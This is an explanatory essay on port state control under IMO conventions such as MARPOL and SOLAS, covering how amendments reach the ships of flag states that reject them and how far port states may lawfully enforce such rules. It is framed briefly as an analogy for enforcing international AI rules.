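# Port state control as enforcement against states that opt out of maritime rules, and whether it could work for AI

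## Who makes and enforces the rules for ships, and how can a state opt out?

Port state control is the inspection of foreign merchant ships by the country whose port they are visiting. Inspectors check that a ship and its crew meet international standards on safety, pollution and working conditions, and they can detain the ship until its owner has fixed any serious faults. The practice developed because the country whose flag a ship flies, which ought to do the checking, sometimes does it badly. A government can decline to accept an international rule, but its ships still have to enter the ports of governments that did accept it. States could refuse international rules on artificial intelligence in much the same way while their companies still needed foreign chips, cloud services and customers. Port state control provides more than four decades of evidence on how much a state gains by such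 a refusal.

### One ship, three countries

Suppose a company in Piraeus, Greece, owns a bulk carrier, a ship for loose cargo such as grain or ore. The ship flies the flag of Liberia and is bringing ore to Rotterdam. Foreign flags are common. At the start of 2025, Greek owners controlled more shipping capacity than those of any other country and kept 88% of it under foreign flags, according to UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025), the yearly survey by the UN's trade and development body. The foreign-flagged share of the world fleet was 70%.

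Every merchant ship must have a country of registration (British government, *Shipping fleet statistics*, 2026), known as its flag state. On the high seas, the flag state's law applies on board. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) lets each state decide which ships can have its nationality, and in return makes the flag state responsible for safety, environmental protection and labour standards. It also requires a "genuine link" between state and ship. The International Chamber of Shipping (2025), the shipowners' trade body, told the US Federal Maritime Commission that this link exists to make sure the flag state carries out its duties. On that reading, a ship can be properly registered in Liberia without having a Liberian owner.

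Liberia has delegated much of the practical work. A private company, LISCR, runs the registry and gives an address in Dulles, Virginia, on the letterhead of its *LEG 113 Meeting Summary* (2026). Classification societies do most of the technical checks. These are private organisations, such as Lloyd's Register and DNV, that write standards for hulls and machinery and send surveyors to ships. Treaties call a society that surveys and certifies ships for a flag state a "recognized organization", and the shipowner pays it for this work. If the bulk carrier passes its surveys, it receives certificates that it must keep on board, and officials in other countries normally accept these as proof that the ship meets the standard, as IMO's *Conventions* explains. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) is the UN agency under which governments negotiate most shipping treaties.

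In Rotterdam, the Netherlands is the port state. Its inspectors may board the ship under the main IMO conventions, including SOLAS (safety of life at sea) and MARPOL (pollution from ships). IMO's *Port State Control* describes these inspections as a "second line of defence" behind the flag state. The port state's power to punish is narrower than its power to inspect. If the ship breaks a rule in Dutch waters, the Netherlands can bring proceedings itself or send the evidence to Liberia. Penalties for offences in international waters are generally Liberia's responsibility, although UNCLOS lets a port state prosecute certain discharges of pollutants there. Greece, where the owner and the profits are, has no formal part in enforcing these conventions against the ship.

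### Why a flag state may enforce weakly

Liberia's register is an open registry, one that accepts foreign-owned ships with few or no nationality requirements. Critics call such registers flags of convenience. The three largest at the start of 2026 were Liberia, with 447 million deadweight tons (a measure of carrying capacity), Panama, with 350 million, and the Marshall Islands, with 318 million, out of a world total of 2.5 billion, according to UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport*. Estimates of the share of the world fleet under open flags depend on which registers are counted. The ten largest open registries hold 55% of the tonnage according to ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*, while Watterson, Osborne and Grant (2020), in *Open registries as an enabler of maritime sanctions evasion*, put the share of all open registries at more than 70%.

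By the same source's count, about thirty states run an open registry, mainly for the income. They compete for owners with lower fees, lighter regulation and quicker certification. An owner who moves to one can typically hire crew from anywhere and pay little tax. Watterson and colleagues cite a 2010 survey in which American ships under flags of convenience had daily operating costs only 37% as high as equivalent ships under the US flag. The US flag is exceptionally expensive, so the saving against most others would be smaller. A registry that spends more on oversight raises its own costs and gives its customers a reason to leave. Changing flags is easy, and one container ship, the *Joint Pacific*, did so seven times among six open registries in the decade or so after it entered service in 2009.

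A 2003 survey found that some open registries were refusing all fishing vessels because the checks required by international fishing rules would have cost more than the vessels brought in. Private management can weaken control further, since the government that owes the treaty duties may not hold the records. In 2002, when a Greek-owned ship under the Cambodian flag was found carrying narcotics, the government in Phnom Penh did not know for more than three days that the ship was registered in Cambodia. The Singaporean company that ran the registry had never given the government a complete list of ships. A 2017 analysis of six contracts between governments and private registry firms found specific terms on data sharing in only two.

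Most of this evidence comes from research on smuggling and sanctions, where the usual problem is not knowing who owns a ship, and it doesn't show that the ships are unsafe. The largest open registries do well on safety. The Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* places Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands on the White List, the best of three grades that European and Canadian inspectors give to flags, though Panama is near the bottom of that list. The worst grades go to smaller registries such as those of Cameroon, Tanzania and Comoros. The International Chamber of Shipping (ICS), which represents shipowners, rates the large open registries even more favorably. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that the five largest each have at most one potential negative indicator out of 19. The ICS speaks for owners who use these flags, so the inspectors' grades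 deserve more weight, but both sets of ratings show that an open registry need not be lax. A large registry has its own reason to care about its record, because inspectors look more often at ships whose flag has a bad one, and delays cost its customers money.

No authority above the flag state can compel it to follow the rules. The IMO cannot enforce its conventions. No binding international framework governs how states register ships, and new guidelines of April 2026 on the subject are only advisory, according to Professional Mariner's *New IMO guidelines target ships flying false flags*. The IMO does audit its member states, including their supervision of recognized organizations. Under the audit rules that the IMO (2025) revised in December 2025, other member states see the findings, but the public gets the full report only if the audited state agrees. Otherwise, the public gets a graphic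 showing how far the state has implemented its obligations.

### How a rule is made, and two ways to stay outside it

The discussion so far concerns states that have accepted a rule but may neglect it. A state can also decline to accept a rule, and then it has no obligation to follow it.

The simplest way for a state to opt out is never to join a convention, which leaves it a non-party. IMO is responsible for more than 50 conventions and agreements, and each binds only the governments that have formally consented to it. Signing is often not enough, because a state that signs subject to ratification must also deposit an instrument of ratification before the treaty binds it.

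The second way concerns amendments. The conventions have to keep up with shipping technology, which changes quickly, but the older procedure for amending them was too slow. An amendment took effect only after a fixed proportion of the parties, usually two thirds, had explicitly accepted it, and governments were slow to do so. Between 1966 and 1973, governments adopted six sets of amendments to the 1960 version of SOLAS, and none received enough acceptances to enter into force.

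The remedy was tacit acceptance, which treats silence as consent. Once the parties have adopted an amendment, it takes effect on a set date unless enough of them object beforehand. For most of the technical annexes to the present SOLAS, of 1974, the amendment fails only if one of two groups objects:

- more than one third of the contracting governments, or
- governments whose merchant fleets together make up at least 50% of the world's gross tonnage.

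The standard waiting period is two years. When governments adopt an amendment, they can set a different period of at least one year by a two-thirds majority, according to the treaty text on i-law. Amendments now generally enter into force within 18 to 24 months.

The tonnage test means that a few big registries acting together might be able to stop a SOLAS amendment for everyone. At the start of 2025, Liberia, Panama, the Marshall Islands and Singapore together had about 51% of world capacity by UNCTAD's figures, which would put them at or near the threshold. The comparison is rough because UNCTAD's figures are in deadweight tons and the treaty counts gross tonnage.

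If objections fall short of the threshold, the amendment enters into force for the other parties, and an objecting state remains in the convention without being bound by the change. Both this state and the non-party are "non-accepting states" with respect to the rule. Their position is lawful, and the IMO's audits cover only obligations that have entered into force for the audited state.

Tacit acceptance applies only after a rule is adopted, and a rule can stall before then. On 4 December 2026, the IMO's member states postponed for the second time a decision on the Net-Zero Framework, which would set a fuel standard and a price on greenhouse gas emissions from international shipping. Most countries backed the core design, but disagreements with a handful of others delayed the decision, according to World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty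 It Needs* (2026). A government that can block adoption doesn't need to opt out, because no state's inspectors can apply a rule that hasn't been adopted.

### From the Hague memorandum to nine regional regimes

Port states had the power to inspect foreign ships long before they coordinated their inspections. Coordination began in western Europe, where several maritime authorities drew up a memorandum in The Hague in 1978 to check living and working conditions on ships against Convention No. 147 of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency. The memorandum was about to take effect when, on 16 March 1978, the supertanker *Amoco Cadiz* ran aground off Brittany. The ship, which belonged to an American oil company and flew the Liberian flag, spilled about 68 million gallons of crude oil, according to the Paris MoU (2021). The public outcry led to a much broader agreement.

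Ministers from fourteen European countries met in December 1980 to work out a replacement, and authorities from fourteen countries signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control in January 1982. It took effect on 1 July that year and covered safety at sea and pollution as well as the original subject, working conditions, according to the Paris MoU's *History*. Inspectors at first checked ships against seven IMO and ILO conventions (Paris MoU, 2022). The memorandum now has 27 active member authorities, including Canada's. The members suspended Russia in May 2022.

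The Paris MoU is an administrative agreement between maritime authorities, whose members apply existing conventions to ships and which created no new rules. However, a 2009 directive makes decisions of the MoU's governing committee binding on EU countries, according to *Regional Memoranda of Understanding* by EMSA, the EU's maritime safety agency.

Two practical problems made a regional arrangement attractive. A ship on a European voyage may call at several countries within days, and without shared records each country might repeat the same inspection or assume that another had done it. A port that inspects more strictly than its neighbours also risks losing traffic to them, much as a strict registry risks losing ships. Common inspection standards reduce that risk, and IMO lists a level playing field between ports among the benefits of regional coordination.

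Other regions copied the model, with the IMO's encouragement. Latin American authorities signed the Viña del Mar agreement in 1992, and Caribbean and Mediterranean memoranda followed in 1996 and 1997, according to a chronology on zaidan.info. The Tokyo MoU, for Asia and the Pacific, dates from December 1993 and took effect the following April. The Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025* lists 22 members, including China, Japan and Australia, but also Panama, the Marshall Islands and Vanuatu, so some of the states that sell flags also belong to the group that inspects ships. Later agreements for west and central Africa, the Black Sea, the Indian Ocean and the Persian Gulf brought the number of regional regimes to nine. The United States is not a member of any of them. Its Coast Guard runs a separate national system and attends the Paris and Tokyo meetings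 as an observer.

This network was a response to flag states that accepted rules but failed to apply them. A state that never accepted a rule is a harder case. Suppose that Liberia objects to a new MARPOL amendment and the Netherlands does not. Once the amendment enters into force, Liberia has no duty to write it into law or to certify ships against it. But when a Liberian-flagged ship delivers ore to Rotterdam, the inspectors there work for a government that is bound by the amendment. They have instructions for ships whose flag states stayed out. The contents list in CIL's *1982 Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control* shows that the memorandum's first annex deals with "Ships of Non-Parties". Several conventions also require their parties to give such ships no more favourable treatment than any others. Liberia's objection therefore may not protect its ships from being held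 to the amendment in Rotterdam.

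## How can an amendment reach the ships of a state that rejected it?

A state that rejects a MARPOL amendment is treated as a non-party for that amendment alone, and the other parties must not treat non-parties' ships more leniently than parties' ships. These rules come from two passages in article 16, on amendments, and one in article 5, on certificates and inspections, which together produce this result.

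### The three clauses in MARPOL

MARPOL's articles set out general duties, and its six annexes contain the technical rules on subjects such as oil (Annex I) and air pollution (Annex VI). Article 16, reprinted in a schedule to South Africa's *Marine Pollution (Prevention of Pollution from Ships) Act, 1986* (1986), lets the parties adopt an amendment to an annex by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. Tacit acceptance then works much as it does under SOLAS, except that objections from exactly a third of the parties can block the amendment. Governments have at least ten months to object, and an amendment that is not blocked enters into force six months after the deadline. For one recent set of changes to Annex VI, the deadline was 1 September 2025 and the changes took effect on 1 March 2026.

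Article 16(2)(g)(ii) lets individual parties opt out. The amendment enters into force for every party except those that have declared beforehand that they do not accept it, or that it needs their express approval. On the natural reading, a government can make either declaration until the day the amendment takes effect. A government that missed the September deadline for the Annex VI changes just mentioned could no longer help to block them, but it still had six months to opt out.

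In the earlier example, Liberia objects to an amendment and the Netherlands accepts it. Under Article 16(4)(b), other parties are to treat a state that has declined to accept an amendment to an annex as "a non-Party only for the purpose of application of that Amendment".

The third clause is article 5(4) of MARPOL, the *International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships* (1973). Parties "shall apply" the convention's requirements to ships of non-parties as far as necessary to ensure that those ships get no more favourable treatment. Liberia is a non-party for this one amendment, so Dutch inspectors must apply the amended rule to the Liberian bulk carrier in Rotterdam, just as they would to a ship from Greece, which accepted it.

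The wording makes this a duty, so a port state that lets the Liberian ship off is itself in breach, at least on paper. IMO's *2025 Non-exhaustive List of Obligations* (2025), which helps auditors decide what to examine in a member state, lists article 5(4) among the obligations of MARPOL's parties.

The ship's certificates also lose some of their force. Under article 5(1), a certificate that one party issues in accordance with the regulations is as valid in another party's port as one of that party's own. Inspectors must normally check only that it is on board and valid, unless they have clear grounds for believing that the ship does not match it. Parties don't have to accept a non-party's certificates in this way. For the purposes of the amendment, Liberia therefore can't settle the matter by certifying that the ship meets the old rule. A later section covers how inspectors judge a ship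 without the right certificate.

The word "only" in article 16(4)(b) means that Liberia remains a party for every other purpose, so the Netherlands must still accept its certificates under the rest of MARPOL. If Dutch officials unduly delay the ship, article 7 entitles it to compensation. If the two governments disagree about what the convention means, either can take the dispute to arbitration under article 10. Algeria, however, declared when it joined that it would arbitrate only if every party to the dispute agreed.

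Although Liberia joined the convention long ago, reading article 5(4)'s phrase "non-Parties to the Convention" to exclude Liberia would leave article 16(4)(b) with almost no effect. The opt-out clause has already released Liberia from the amendment, so the non-party label can only change how other states deal with Liberia, and article 5(4) is MARPOL's main rule on how parties deal with the ships of non-parties.

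MARPOL's optional annexes support the same conclusion. A state joining the convention could decline Annex III (packaged harmful substances), Annex IV (sewage) or Annex V (garbage). Australia, Belgium and Canada all initially declined all three, according to the Dutch government's treaty database entry for the *International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships, 1973* (1973). Under article 14(3), a state that declines an annex has no obligations and can claim no privileges in matters related to that annex, and references to "Parties" do not include it in those matters. The drafters had thus already split membership by subject, and article 16(4)(b) does the same for a single amendment.

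Equal treatment also protects the objector's ships from some demands. Unless an amendment provides otherwise, changes to a ship's structure apply only to ships ordered after the change takes effect or, if there is no building contract, to ships whose keel is laid after that date. A new rule on hull design would therefore normally exempt older Dutch ships, and inspectors could not use Article 5(4) to apply it to older Liberian ones.

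### Has a state that is still deciding "declined"?

Under the opt-out clause, a government can either refuse the amendment outright or notify the IMO's Secretary-General that the amendment needs its express approval. Governments whose constitutions require a vote in parliament have a reason to choose the second. Either declaration keeps the amendment from binding the state. But article 16(4)(b) applies only to a party that "has declined to accept" an amendment, and MARPOL doesn't define the phrase.

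A flag state could argue that it has not declined the amendment, because its parliament has yet to vote and may well vote yes. Article 16 lists the two declarations separately, and the non-party clause seems to cover only one of them. The drafters could easily have included both if they had wanted to.

The opposite argument rests on the tacit procedure, in which silence counts as acceptance. A government that speaks up specifically to prevent acceptance has, for the time being, declined to accept. MARPOL also sets no deadline for the approval, so if the non-party clause did not apply, a government could ask for time, do nothing for ten years, and keep the full benefit of its certificates abroad while its own ships ignored the rule. No government would then have a reason to object openly, and the clause would apply only to those that had done so instead of asking for time.

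This second reading seems better, but the text is ambiguous. Even the narrow reading would not fully protect the ship. Article 5(1) covers only certificates that comply with "the Regulations", and a port state that has accepted the amendment could argue that this means the regulations as amended. The flag state would reply that the old regulations still apply between the two states.

The question became less hypothetical when Costa Rica joined MARPOL on 27 November 2025, with effect from 27 February 2026, and attached a reservation to article 16. Under the reservation, an amendment takes effect in Costa Rica without a vote of the legislature if it counts as a "lower-ranking" protocol derived from the convention, a category in the Costa Rican constitution. "Substantive" amendments take effect only after approval under the constitution's procedures. Costa Rica made the same reservation when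 it joined Annex VI, which has its own treaty, the *Protocol of 1997 to amend the International Convention* (1997).

Article 16 allows a party to ask for express approval of a particular amendment. Costa Rica has in effect asked in advance for every amendment it may come to regard as substantive. Its reservation doesn't mention the express-approval procedure, indicate who decides whether an amendment is substantive, or commit Costa Rica to telling other governments what it has decided. The lack of a commitment to tell other governments would matter to an inspector. Article 16(9) requires parties to notify the Secretary-General in writing of any acceptance or objection, and the Secretary-General informs the other parties, but Costa Rica could classify an amendment as substantive under its constitution without any such notice.

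The reservation does not refuse any amendment, so the argument about the word "declined" also applies to it. If a substantive amendment enters into force while Costa Rica's legislature is still considering it, a port state could treat Costa Rican ships as ships of a non-party on that point. Costa Rica could answer that it has not finished its approval process, and that it joined on these terms and nobody protested. In January 2026, the Dutch database listed no objections to the reservation. Under the general law of treaties, a state normally counts as having accepted a reservation if it does not object within twelve months of receiving notice of it, and for most parties that period ends around the end of 2026.

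Accepting Costa Rica's reservation would not necessarily settle how to treat its ships. Other governments would be agreeing that amendments may take effect late for Costa Rica, but not necessarily that Costa Rican ships are exempt in their ports in the meantime. Few merchant ships fly the Costa Rican flag, so the case matters little in practice, but port states would need an answer quickly if Panama or Liberia made the same reservation.

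### SOLAS reaches a similar result by another route

SOLAS has a clause much like MARPOL's article 5(4), in article I(3) of a separate 1988 protocol. Parties to the protocol must apply the requirements of both the convention and the protocol to ships of states that are not party to them, so that those ships get no more favourable treatment. The clause clearly covers a state that never joined.

It does not plainly cover a state that joined and later objected to an amendment. Article VIII, which governs amendments to SOLAS, has no equivalent of MARPOL's rule that an objector counts as a non-party. Instead, a government that has accepted an amendment may deny the benefit of the convention to certificates from a state that objected, so far as they concern the subject of the amendment.

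The practical difference may be small, because an inspector in Rotterdam can disregard the Liberian certificate on that point and look at the equipment. But SOLAS gives the port state a weaker legal basis than MARPOL does. Under MARPOL the port state must apply the amended rule to the objector's ships, whereas article VIII of SOLAS only frees it from having to accept the objector's paperwork. The text of SOLAS doesn't make clear whether a port state must also act against such a ship. One could read the objector as a non-party by analogy with MARPOL, but SOLAS dates from 1974, a year after MARPOL, and its drafters chose different words.

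SOLAS is clearer than MARPOL about governments that need more time. Before an amendment takes effect, a government can exempt itself from it for up to a year, or longer if two thirds of the parties agree when they adopt the amendment. During that period, the other governments must keep accepting its certificates. SOLAS gives this protection only to states that are temporarily late, not to states that refuse the amendment. MARPOL sets no time limit on an express-approval declaration and does not specify its consequences for the state's ships, which is why the argument over Costa Rica is possible.

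Four other conventions have parallel clauses:

- Article X(5) of the STCW convention, on the training and certification of seafarers, requires parties to apply its inspection provisions so that ships of non-parties get no more favourable treatment.
- Article 3(3) of the anti-fouling convention of 2001, which restricts toxic hull paints, uses nearly the same words as MARPOL.
- Article 3(3) of the ballast water convention of 2004, which is meant to stop ships from carrying species between seas, does the same.
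- Article V(7) of the Maritime Labour Convention of 2006 requires members to ensure that ships of states that have not ratified it do not receive more favourable treatment than ships of states that have.

The anti-fouling and ballast water conventions also copy MARPOL's amendment rule. A party that declines an amendment to an annex is treated as a non-party for that amendment, so the no-more-favourable-treatment clause applies to its ships in the same way. The clauses in the STCW and labour conventions refer only to ships of states that haven't joined the convention at all, so on their own they don't settle whether a port state can apply a later amendment to the ships of a party that rejected it.

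### A port state applies only what it has accepted

A port state that has itself declined an amendment has no duty under MARPOL to apply it to visiting ships, and MARPOL gives it no basis for doing so. Article 16(4)(b) makes no distinction between flag states and port states, so the port state is also a non-party for that amendment, and Article 5(4) imposes its duty on parties.

The IMO's guidance for inspectors includes the same limit. Paragraph 1.2.4 of *Procedures for Port State Control, 2017* advises parties to apply only those provisions "which are in force and which they have accepted". The next paragraph allows for voluntary early implementation of SOLAS amendments, where a flag state lets its ships follow a new rule before it takes effect. The 2023 edition, resolution A.1185(33), kept the limit.

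A new edition, resolution A.1206(34), replaced that one in January 2026 and very probably keeps the limit. Bahamas Maritime Authority's *IMO Procedures for Port State Control 2025* (2026), a notice to shipowners, reports that most of the changes are in the appendices rather than the core chapters, which contain the limit. The list of main changes in Panama Maritime Authority's *Procedure for Port State Control (PSC), 2025 amendments* (2026) includes nothing about which amendments a port state should apply. Both registries have good reason to watch for such a change, since it would affect their ships in foreign ports.

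The new edition does change how much an inspector can do about an amendment that applies. According to the Bahamas Maritime Authority, inspectors now have clear grounds to detain a ship that lacks the energy efficiency and carbon intensity documents required by Annex VI. Such requirements entered the annex by amendment. If a flag state had rejected them, its ships would have had no reason to carry the documents except to satisfy foreign ports.

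The Paris MoU turns the guidance into a commitment between maritime authorities. Under section 2.3, each authority will apply the conventions its state has joined and any amendments in force that its state has accepted. This rule appears in the text that took effect in July 1996, which the Dutch government published as *Memorandum van overeenstemming inzake toezicht op schepen door de havenstaat*, and in the later version of the *Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control* in Latvia's legal database. The members have amended the memorandum many times since, most recently with effect from July 2025, but inspectors still check ships against a list of "relevant instruments", according to the Paris MoU's *The Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control*.

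Section 2.3 also helps fill the gap in SOLAS. Once a state has accepted an amendment, the amended convention becomes the "relevant instrument" for its inspectors. Section 1.2 commits each authority to ensuring that foreign merchant ships meet the relevant instruments "without discrimination as to flag". Together, these sections lead a Dutch inspector to apply an accepted SOLAS amendment to every ship that calls, including a Liberian one, without deciding whether Liberia is a party, a non-party or something in between. The memorandum can't change what SOLAS requires of Liberia, but it gives the inspector a uniform instruction, and article VIII of SOLAS leaves room for it by withdrawing protection from the objector's certificates.

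The limit on port states can also leave gaps in regional enforcement. The Paris MoU requires authorities that join to have ratified the relevant conventions, so a European port is unlikely to be outside MARPOL or SOLAS altogether. But a member that has ratified a convention can still object to an amendment, and its ports would then stop enforcing that amendment while its neighbours continued. Panama and the Marshall Islands are among the inspecting authorities in the Tokyo MoU, and if either objected to an amendment as a flag state, its own inspectors would also be unable to enforce it. Costa Rica's reservation also limits its own inspectors, who have no treaty basis for applying a substantive amendment to foreign ships until Costa Rica approves it.

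None of this prevents a government from setting conditions for entry to its ports under its own law. The Paris memorandum expressly leaves national powers intact, and the United States declared when it joined Annex VI that the protocol does not forbid stricter emission or fuel standards as a condition of entry. A government that sets such conditions can't rely on the treaty clauses described here. The next section covers whether international law allows it to set them.

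### A worked example

Annex VI sets a minimum energy efficiency for ships already in service, which the IMO measures with an index called the EEXI. An amendment that took effect in November 2022 introduced the rule. Liberia did not object to the amendment, but suppose it had. The bulk carrier from the earlier example has never had its index calculated, carries no EEXI documents, and calls at ports in three states.

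| Position of the port state | Does port state control cover the EEXI rule? | What happens to the Liberian ship |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the amendment | Yes. Liberia counts as a non-party for this amendment, and its ships may not get more favourable treatment. | Inspectors can require evidence that the ship meets the rule, and can detain it if it doesn't. |
| Also objected to the amendment | No. The port state is itself a non-party for this amendment. | Inspectors apply the rest of Annex VI and leave out the EEXI rule. |
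| Never joined Annex VI | No. The whole of Annex VI is outside its treaty obligations. | Inspectors apply only the conventions and annexes that the port state has joined. |

The table leaves out any rules port states have made under their own law. The third row applies to a fair number of states. The Dutch database lists 111 parties to Annex VI, including Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands. Egypt and Pakistan have joined MARPOL but are not on the Annex VI list. Cameroon, Tanzania and Comoros, three of the flags with the worst inspection grades in Europe, are not on it either. When their ships call at Rotterdam, they are therefore non-party ships for the whole annex.

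Suppose that a ship flagged in Greece, which accepted the amendment, also lacks the EEXI documents and calls at the same three ports. Inspectors in the second and third ports would not pursue the missing documents for either ship. But Greece, unlike Liberia, would still have a duty to enforce the rule against its own ship wherever it sailed. Liberia's objection therefore exempts its ships only on the high seas and in ports whose governments also stayed out.

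The value of that exemption depends partly on the kind of rule. A ship has the same hull and engine in every port, so if it calls at even one port in a state that accepted an efficiency standard, its owner has to meet that standard for the whole voyage. With a limit on the sulphur content of fuel, the ship can burn compliant fuel where inspectors apply the limit and cheaper fuel elsewhere. A state's objection to a fuel rule could therefore save an owner money even if the ship visited Rotterdam every month.

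The amendment's reach also depends on how many port states have accepted it, and the tacit procedure makes it likely that most have. Annex VI has 111 parties, so 37 objections would block an amendment for everyone. If 36 governments with less than half of world tonnage objected, the amendment would enter into force and the other 75 would have to apply it to the ships of the 36. Some of the 75 could still leave, since a party can opt out or ask for express approval between the deadline for objections and the date of entry into force. These late declarations do not count towards the blocking threshold. Trade matters as well as the number of governments, since 75 governments with few large ports would put much less pressure on Liberian owners than a group that included China, the Netherlands and Singapore.

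## Is it lawful to hold a ship to a rule its flag state did not accept?

The no-more-favourable-treatment clauses set out how a port state must treat ships from states that have not accepted the rules. But the parties made these promises only to one another, so a government that stayed outside can ask what gives them the right to apply the clauses to its ships.

### The objection from consent

Under article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty creates no duties or rights for a third state, meaning a state that is not a party to it, without that state's consent. Under article 35, a third state takes on a duty only if the parties intended to create one and the state expressly accepts it in writing. A legal commentary, *Article 34 General rule regarding third States*, bases the rule on the sovereignty and independence of states but notes that it is not absolute.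 Article 38, reprinted in *Session 11 VCLT Articles 39. and 40*, allows a treaty rule to bind third states once it has become customary law. Custom grows out of the consistent practice of states, so a technical amendment that took effect last year has had little time to become custom.

Cameroon has not joined Annex VI of MARPOL. If Dutch inspectors detain a Cameroonian ship for lacking documents that Annex VI requires, Cameroon can complain that the Netherlands is enforcing rules Cameroon never accepted. Kopela, in *Port-state Jurisdiction, Extraterritoriality and the Protection of Global Commons* (2016), acknowledges that imposing rules on states that have not accepted them can look like "green imperialism" and an infringement of state equality.

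Liberia could not take this complaint as far, because it consented to MARPOL's rule on declined amendments when it joined.

### Entry to a port is on the port state's terms

The main reply to Cameroon is that the Netherlands is making a demand of the ship, not of Cameroon. Ports are part of a state's territory, and in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986) the International Court of Justice accepted that a coastal state's sovereignty allows it to regulate access to its ports.

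Two provisions of UNCLOS reflect the same power. Article 25(2) lets a coastal state take the necessary steps to prevent ships from breaching the conditions for admission to its internal waters or ports. Article 211(3) requires states that set pollution requirements as a condition of entry to publish them and notify the IMO. As Kopela points out, under article 211(5) a state's pollution rules for its exclusive economic zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles from the coast, must conform to generally accepted international standards. Article 211(3) contains no such limit, so conditions of entry can be stricter than the international rules.

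Foreign ships have no general right to enter a port, although a ship in distress does, and a treaty can grant access. Baumgartner and Oliver's *Conditions on Entry of Foreign-Flag Vessels into US Ports* reaches the same conclusion from an American military perspective: a port state may restrict the entry of any foreign vessel unless it has clearly granted a right of entry. The United States has used this power for decades. Since 1996 it has required ships bound for the Great Lakes to exchange their ballast water at sea first, according to an appeal to the US Senate on UNCLOS Debate. Governments did not adopt the ballast water convention until 2004.

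On this view, Cameroon has no new duty. It does not have to change its laws or issue different certificates, and its ships can stay away from Rotterdam. If a ship enters, it must follow local law, much as a British driver in France must keep to the right.

The EU's Court of Justice used similar reasoning in *Poulsen* (1992), which Kopela describes. A European regulation banned ships from keeping on board salmon caught outside member states' waters, in line with a treaty on North Atlantic salmon. Danish prosecutors charged the master and owner of the *Onkel Sam*, a ship registered outside the European Community. The court accepted that the treaty could not be invoked against a third state's ship. But it held that the Community's own law applied to the ship while it was in port, and that the authorities could confiscate the cargo there.

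The port state's legal basis for acting against the ship is therefore its own authority, which article 5(4) of MARPOL obliges it to use. Marten (2013) likewise writes in *Port State Jurisdiction in New Zealand* that inspection clauses in shipping treaties confirm a power that port states already have.

### Equipment that a ship takes back to sea

The reply is weaker when a rule affects what a ship does after it leaves port. A ship that fits new equipment to meet Rotterdam's requirements will still have that equipment on board as it crosses the Atlantic, where the flag state has exclusive jurisdiction.

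Inspectors in Rotterdam are acting on Dutch territory, but that alone does not make it lawful to hold a foreign ship to a rule its flag state did not accept. Ryngaert and Ringbom (2016), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on port states, distinguish the power to make a rule from the power to enforce it. A state can enforce only rules that it had the authority to make, so the question is whether the Netherlands may make rules about a foreign ship's equipment.

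New Zealand's Court of Appeal gave a restrictive answer in *Sellers v Maritime Safety Inspector* (1998). William Sellers, the master of a Maltese-registered yacht, let it leave for an overseas port without clearance. New Zealand required yachts sailing overseas to carry a radio and an emergency locator beacon, and Sellers objected on religious grounds.

The court quashed his conviction. It reasoned that UNCLOS bars coastal states from imposing their own equipment rules on foreign ships passing through their territorial sea, and inferred that they had no such power on the high seas either. It concluded that a port state could not set requirements that went beyond generally accepted international standards and had effect on the high seas. The court added that a port state's powers covered only ships in a hazardous condition.

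Marten argues that the court was wrong because the offence took place entirely in port. New Zealand law required the radio to be on board at departure, and Sellers could have thrown it overboard once he had left territorial waters. A shipowner can't remove a double hull after departure, but Marten thinks the main restraints on rules requiring one are economic and political, because a port that demands too much will lose traffic and annoy other governments.

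Marten reports that two other specialists, Erik Molenaar and Henrik Ringbom, also reject the judgment. Molenaar faults the court for not discussing the fact that ships have no general right to enter ports. Ringbom observes that, by the court's logic, most of the world's port states are acting unlawfully when they apply their own shipping standards. But Ringbom is more cautious about remedies, and in a passage that Kopela quotes, he doubts whether a port state could force a ship to install equipment that no international rule required.

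Marten also warns that the *Sellers* approach would make it impossible to inspect the ships of non-parties. This seems too strong for most IMO rules. The court objected to requirements that exceeded generally accepted standards, and there is a good argument that an amendment in force for most maritime states is such a standard. The limit to hazardous ships would restrict port state control more. A ship without energy efficiency documents is not dangerous to sail, so under *Sellers* New Zealand probably could not hold it for lacking them.

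The judgment binds only New Zealand's courts, and a Swedish environmental court reached a different result in 2006. Ryngaert and Ringbom report that the Swedish court let the port of Helsingborg impose its own equipment requirements on regular ferries to reduce nitrogen oxide emissions in the port. Sweden had a stronger local interest than New Zealand because the ferries were polluting its harbour.

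### Conduct that ended before the ship arrived

A rule about conduct at sea is harder to justify as a local rule. If a ship discharges oil in mid-ocean, the offence may end days before the ship reaches port. Article 218 of UNCLOS lets port states prosecute discharges on the high seas that violate applicable international rules. Lindy Johnson, whom Kopela cites, reads the article as applying even if the flag state has not joined the treaty that contains the rule. But the article doesn't cover discharges that break only the port state's national standards, and governments hardly ever use it. Ryngaert and Ringbom attribute this to cost, since the port state would pay for prosecutions that mostly benefit others.

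For conduct outside article 218, whether enforcement is lawful depends largely on what the port state does to the ship. Molenaar's *Port State Jurisdiction* (2007) argues that a port state needs an adequate legal link to the conduct, and that the type of enforcement also matters. Refusing entry withholds a benefit the ship had no right to, whereas a fine or an arrest is a punishment and needs a firmer legal basis. EJIL: Talk!'s *Port State Jurisdiction Beyond Oceans Governance* (2017) applied this distinction to several Gulf states' closure of their ports to ships that had called at Qatar. It concluded that general international law allowed these states to refuse entry purely because of what a ship had done elsewhere, but that they probably could not have fined it.

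The result is odd because, as Ryngaert and Ringbom note, a ban from every EU port would usually cost an owner far more than a fine. A government that wants to be confident it is acting lawfully may therefore have to choose the harsher measure. Kopela thinks the ordinary limits on jurisdiction also apply to conditions of entry, and would require a reasonable link between the port state and the conduct.

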